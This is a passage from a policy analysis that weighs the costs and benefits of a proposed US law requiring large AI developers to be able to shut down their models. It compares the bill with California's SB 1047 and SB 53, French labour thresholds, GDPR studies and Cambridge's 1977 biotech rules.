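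Losing foreign customers is a more plausible way for a shutdown law to hurt American developers. If fear of a shutdown order drove away customers worth 1% of revenue, a company of Anthropic's size would lose $470 million in sales a year, over 20 times the hypothetical compliance cost. Those customers would face a similar risk with Chinese suppliers, since Beijing can already suspend a public AI service, so European suppliers might benefit more.

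### Waiting until Congress understands AI

Rand Paul objects mainly to the timing. A News reported that he argued Congress should understand AI better before imposing broad requirements. A rule written without that understanding can be expensive to follow and useless in practice. Paul would be proved right if, for example, developers spent a year building shutdown switches for hosted chatbots and the dangerous systems turned out to run somewhere else.

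Waiting also has a downside. Fox News points out that Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, brought lawmakers and technology executives together three years ago to sketch a plan for AI, and that Congress has since passed no law adding guardrails to its development. Another committee might learn more, but John Kennedy had some reason to expect only more delay.

Congress needs to know less to require developers to build a way to shut down a model than to let officials order a shutdown. Developers can build it without knowing what the model will do wrong, but officials have to judge what the model has done wrong and how dangerous that is. Paul's objection is therefore stronger against the power to order a shutdown than against the duty to make one possible, although Kennedy's bill, which Paul blocked, contained only the duty.

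The R Street Institute, where Thierer works, argues that the internet flourished because Congress in the 1990s did not try to solve every hypothetical problem in advance. The light rules probably helped, but no one can observe how the internet would have developed in the United States under heavier ones. The comparison with AI is also limited, because a website in 1996 could not break into a hospital's computers by itself. The argument is more persuasive against requiring a licence for every AI product than against imposing a safety duty on a few developers.

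### The claim that brakes let cars go faster

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network thinks the law would speed developers up. In a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, he compared a shutdown capability to a car's brakes and predicted that developers with control over their agents would "ship faster" and "deploy into higher-stakes markets". A hospital might refuse to let an agent order medicines if nobody could stop it partway through a mistake, but accept the same agent if it had a reliable off switch.

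A developer with a 40% margin needs $50 million in extra sales to cover $20 million in compliance costs. That is about 0.1% of revenue for a company of Anthropic's size but 10% for a company at the revenue threshold, so Beall is more likely to be right about the largest developers.

Railways are a closer comparison than cars because in 1893 the US Congress required air brakes on trains that crossed state lines. George Westinghouse had patented his air brake in 1869. It let the driver brake the whole train from the locomotive, so crews no longer had to turn a handbrake on each car and railways could safely run faster, heavier trains. Passenger railways adopted it fairly quickly. Freight railways were slower, partly because they swapped cars, and one company's brakes were of limited use if the next company's cars had none.

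The railway example supports Beall's claim that control can make a technology more useful. It also shows why companies might neglect a control that would benefit them all. But an AI developer's shutdown switch can work even if its competitors don't install one, so this reason for a law is weaker for AI.

AI developers may need a law for a different reason. Customers can't easily tell a good shutdown switch from a bad one, so if every company claims to have a good one, a company that spends $20 million building one may gain nothing unless outsiders publish test results. A law without published tests might even remove the advantage Beall promises, because every large developer could advertise that it complies.

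Contracts that require a tested switch would be good evidence for Beall's claim, as would lower insurance prices for agents with one. The strongest evidence would be a hospital or bank that had refused to use agents but changed its mind after seeing the results of a drill. A press release from the bill's supporters is weak evidence of what customers will buy.

His claim also applies only to the developer's duty, not to the government's authority to order a shutdown. A hospital may like that the developer can stop a faulty agent but dislike that Homeland Security can take away the model it uses to read scans.

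### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California nearly adopted a shutdown requirement of its own. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers of very large models, before they began training, to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown".

That timing would have made the duty more expensive for newcomers. SB 1047 had no revenue test, so a start-up that raised enough money to train a model above the thresholds would have had to build the switch before it earned anything. The Lieu-Moran bill exempts that start-up, but this leaves its model uncovered.

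SB 1047 became narrower as it moved through the legislature. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and any model likely to perform about as well. Since developers keep finding cheaper ways to reach the same performance, the second criterion could soon have covered much smaller companies. The final bill dropped it and added the $100 million cost test. The bill would also have imposed costs on operators of large computer clusters. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, they would have had to check who their customers were and be able to shut down computers used to train an advanced model.

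Developers of open-weight models objected strongly. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune that programmers would hesitate to build on a downloaded model if someone might later switch it off. The final bill did not justify that fear. Its shutdown duty applied only to models that companies "directly control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

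Their objection to liability was more serious. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* explains that the original developer stayed responsible for its model if someone else modified it using less than $10 million worth of computing. Suppose a company published a model's weights and a stranger spent $200,000 removing its safeguards. If the stranger's version then helped cause a disaster, the state attorney general could have asked a court to fine the company for failing to take reasonable care when it published the weights. A cautious company might have decided never to publish a powerful model. The Lieu-Moran bill contains no such liability, so this effect of SB 1047 is of little use in estimating the burden of a shutdown duty.

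Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and described Californians as "stewards and innovators of the future". Two years before Moran, he used stewardship to explain why he took regulation seriously while rejecting a shutdown law.

His main complaint was that the bill covered models based on their size. He thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law for only the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using it in a risky setting. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

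Newsom's veto message on SB 1047 didn't mention the shutdown requirement or estimate its cost. He did warn that the bill might curtail innovation, but his reasoning applies more to the bill's thresholds than to the shutdown requirement. The Lieu-Moran thresholds keep the cost to small companies low, but they are open to the same criticism. Covering small but dangerous models would answer that criticism and raise the cost.

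Wiener replied that the veto left companies building a powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to Legal Dive. California filled part of that gap a year later, when Newsom signed SB 53. The law kept the 10²⁶ threshold but replaced the cost test with a revenue test, so its heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

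| Requirement | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes, and large developers must publish it |
| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Full-shutdown capability | Yes | No |
| Outside audits | Yes | No |
| Customer checks by computer clusters | Yes | No |

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on safety plans and incident reports and does not require a shutdown capability.

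The Lieu-Moran bill has the same $500 million threshold and 15-day deadline for reporting incidents as SB 53. The companies it would cover probably already have staff who report incidents to California, so a federal report would add little to their costs, and most of the new spending would go on the shutdown switch. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown extremely fast since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. They might have grown faster without it, but a reporting duty on large developers clearly hasn't crippled them. There is no similar evidence yet about a shutdown duty, because SB 1047 never took effect.

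### What regulation did to innovation elsewhere

French labour law provides some of the best evidence that a regulatory threshold can reduce innovation. A French company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff, and spend a minimum amount on training. In *The impact of regulation on innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) used patents to measure how companies responded.

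They found a dip in the share of companies with patents just below 50 employees. When a company's export markets grew for reasons outside its control, it usually innovated more, but companies with 45 to 49 employees responded much less, presumably because growth would have taken them to 50 or more. Using these results in a model of the economy, they estimated that the regulations reduced French innovation by 5.7%.

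That total depends heavily on the model. In a conference presentation of the study, the central estimate was 5.8%, but changing the assumptions produced estimates from 1.3% to 10.1%. The study also didn't measure what workers gained from the regulations.

The harm was confined to small improvements, not radical inventions. Aghion and colleagues distinguished the two by how often later patents cited them. They suggest that a company willing to cross the threshold will aim for an innovation big enough to justify it. A shutdown law might similarly discourage a minor product that would take a company from $490 million to $510 million in revenue, but not a model that could double its sales.

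French labour law and the Lieu-Moran bill both have a sharp threshold, but their costs scale differently with company size. The French rules acted like a tax of about 2.6% on the profits of every company above the threshold, whatever its size. A $20 million shutdown switch would cost a company at the bill's $500 million threshold 10% of its profits, assuming a 40% margin, which is nearly four times the French tax. For a company of Anthropic's size, it would cost about 0.1%. The French study therefore gives reason to worry about companies just over the threshold, but it is a poor guide to the effect on the largest developers. It also covered an economy with tens of thousands of companies near or above the threshold, while the Lieu-Moran bill would affect only a few.

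The European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, gives some evidence of how investors respond to regulation. In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman estimated that the number of weekly venture capital deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States after the law took effect in May 2018. The comparison with the United States accounts for worldwide changes in investment, but not for anything else that may have affected only Europe that year. The study also covered only the first few months, when investors knew least about how regulators would behave.

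The GDPR may have helped big companies too. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites and found that they used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors a week after the law took effect. The sites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and the supplier market became about 17% more concentrated.

Both findings are reasons not to apply AI rules to everyone. The GDPR covers almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data, including a three-person start-up, but the Lieu-Moran bill exempts nearly all the young companies that venture investors fund. The GDPR and the bill are more alike in the uncertainty they create, since investors in 2018 also had to guess how officials would use a new law.

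People who think regulation can help innovation often cite Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different species, and the mayor feared a plague. The city appointed a review board of ordinary residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer. The board heard from scientists for months and recommended allowing the research with safeguards, which the city made law in 1977.

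Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. An opinion article in the Observer claims, without data, that companies settled there "precisely because the ground rules were known". This is plausible, because federal safety guidelines then applied only to federally funded research, and a private company elsewhere couldn't be sure what its town council would do. But Cambridge also had Harvard and MIT, which would have attracted biotechnology companies under almost any rules. Genentech started near San Francisco in 1976, before Cambridge passed its law, and that area became a biotechnology centre too.

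In one way, Cambridge's law is the closest of these examples to a shutdown duty, because it required specific precautions against a specific danger and affected only a few laboratories at first. It shows that such a law need not drive an industry away. It is much less certain that the law attracted the industry, and if it did, it was because companies knew what they had to do. A developer can plan much better for a requirement to stop every copy of its model within ten minutes than for an order that might follow a mistake in "another high-stakes context".
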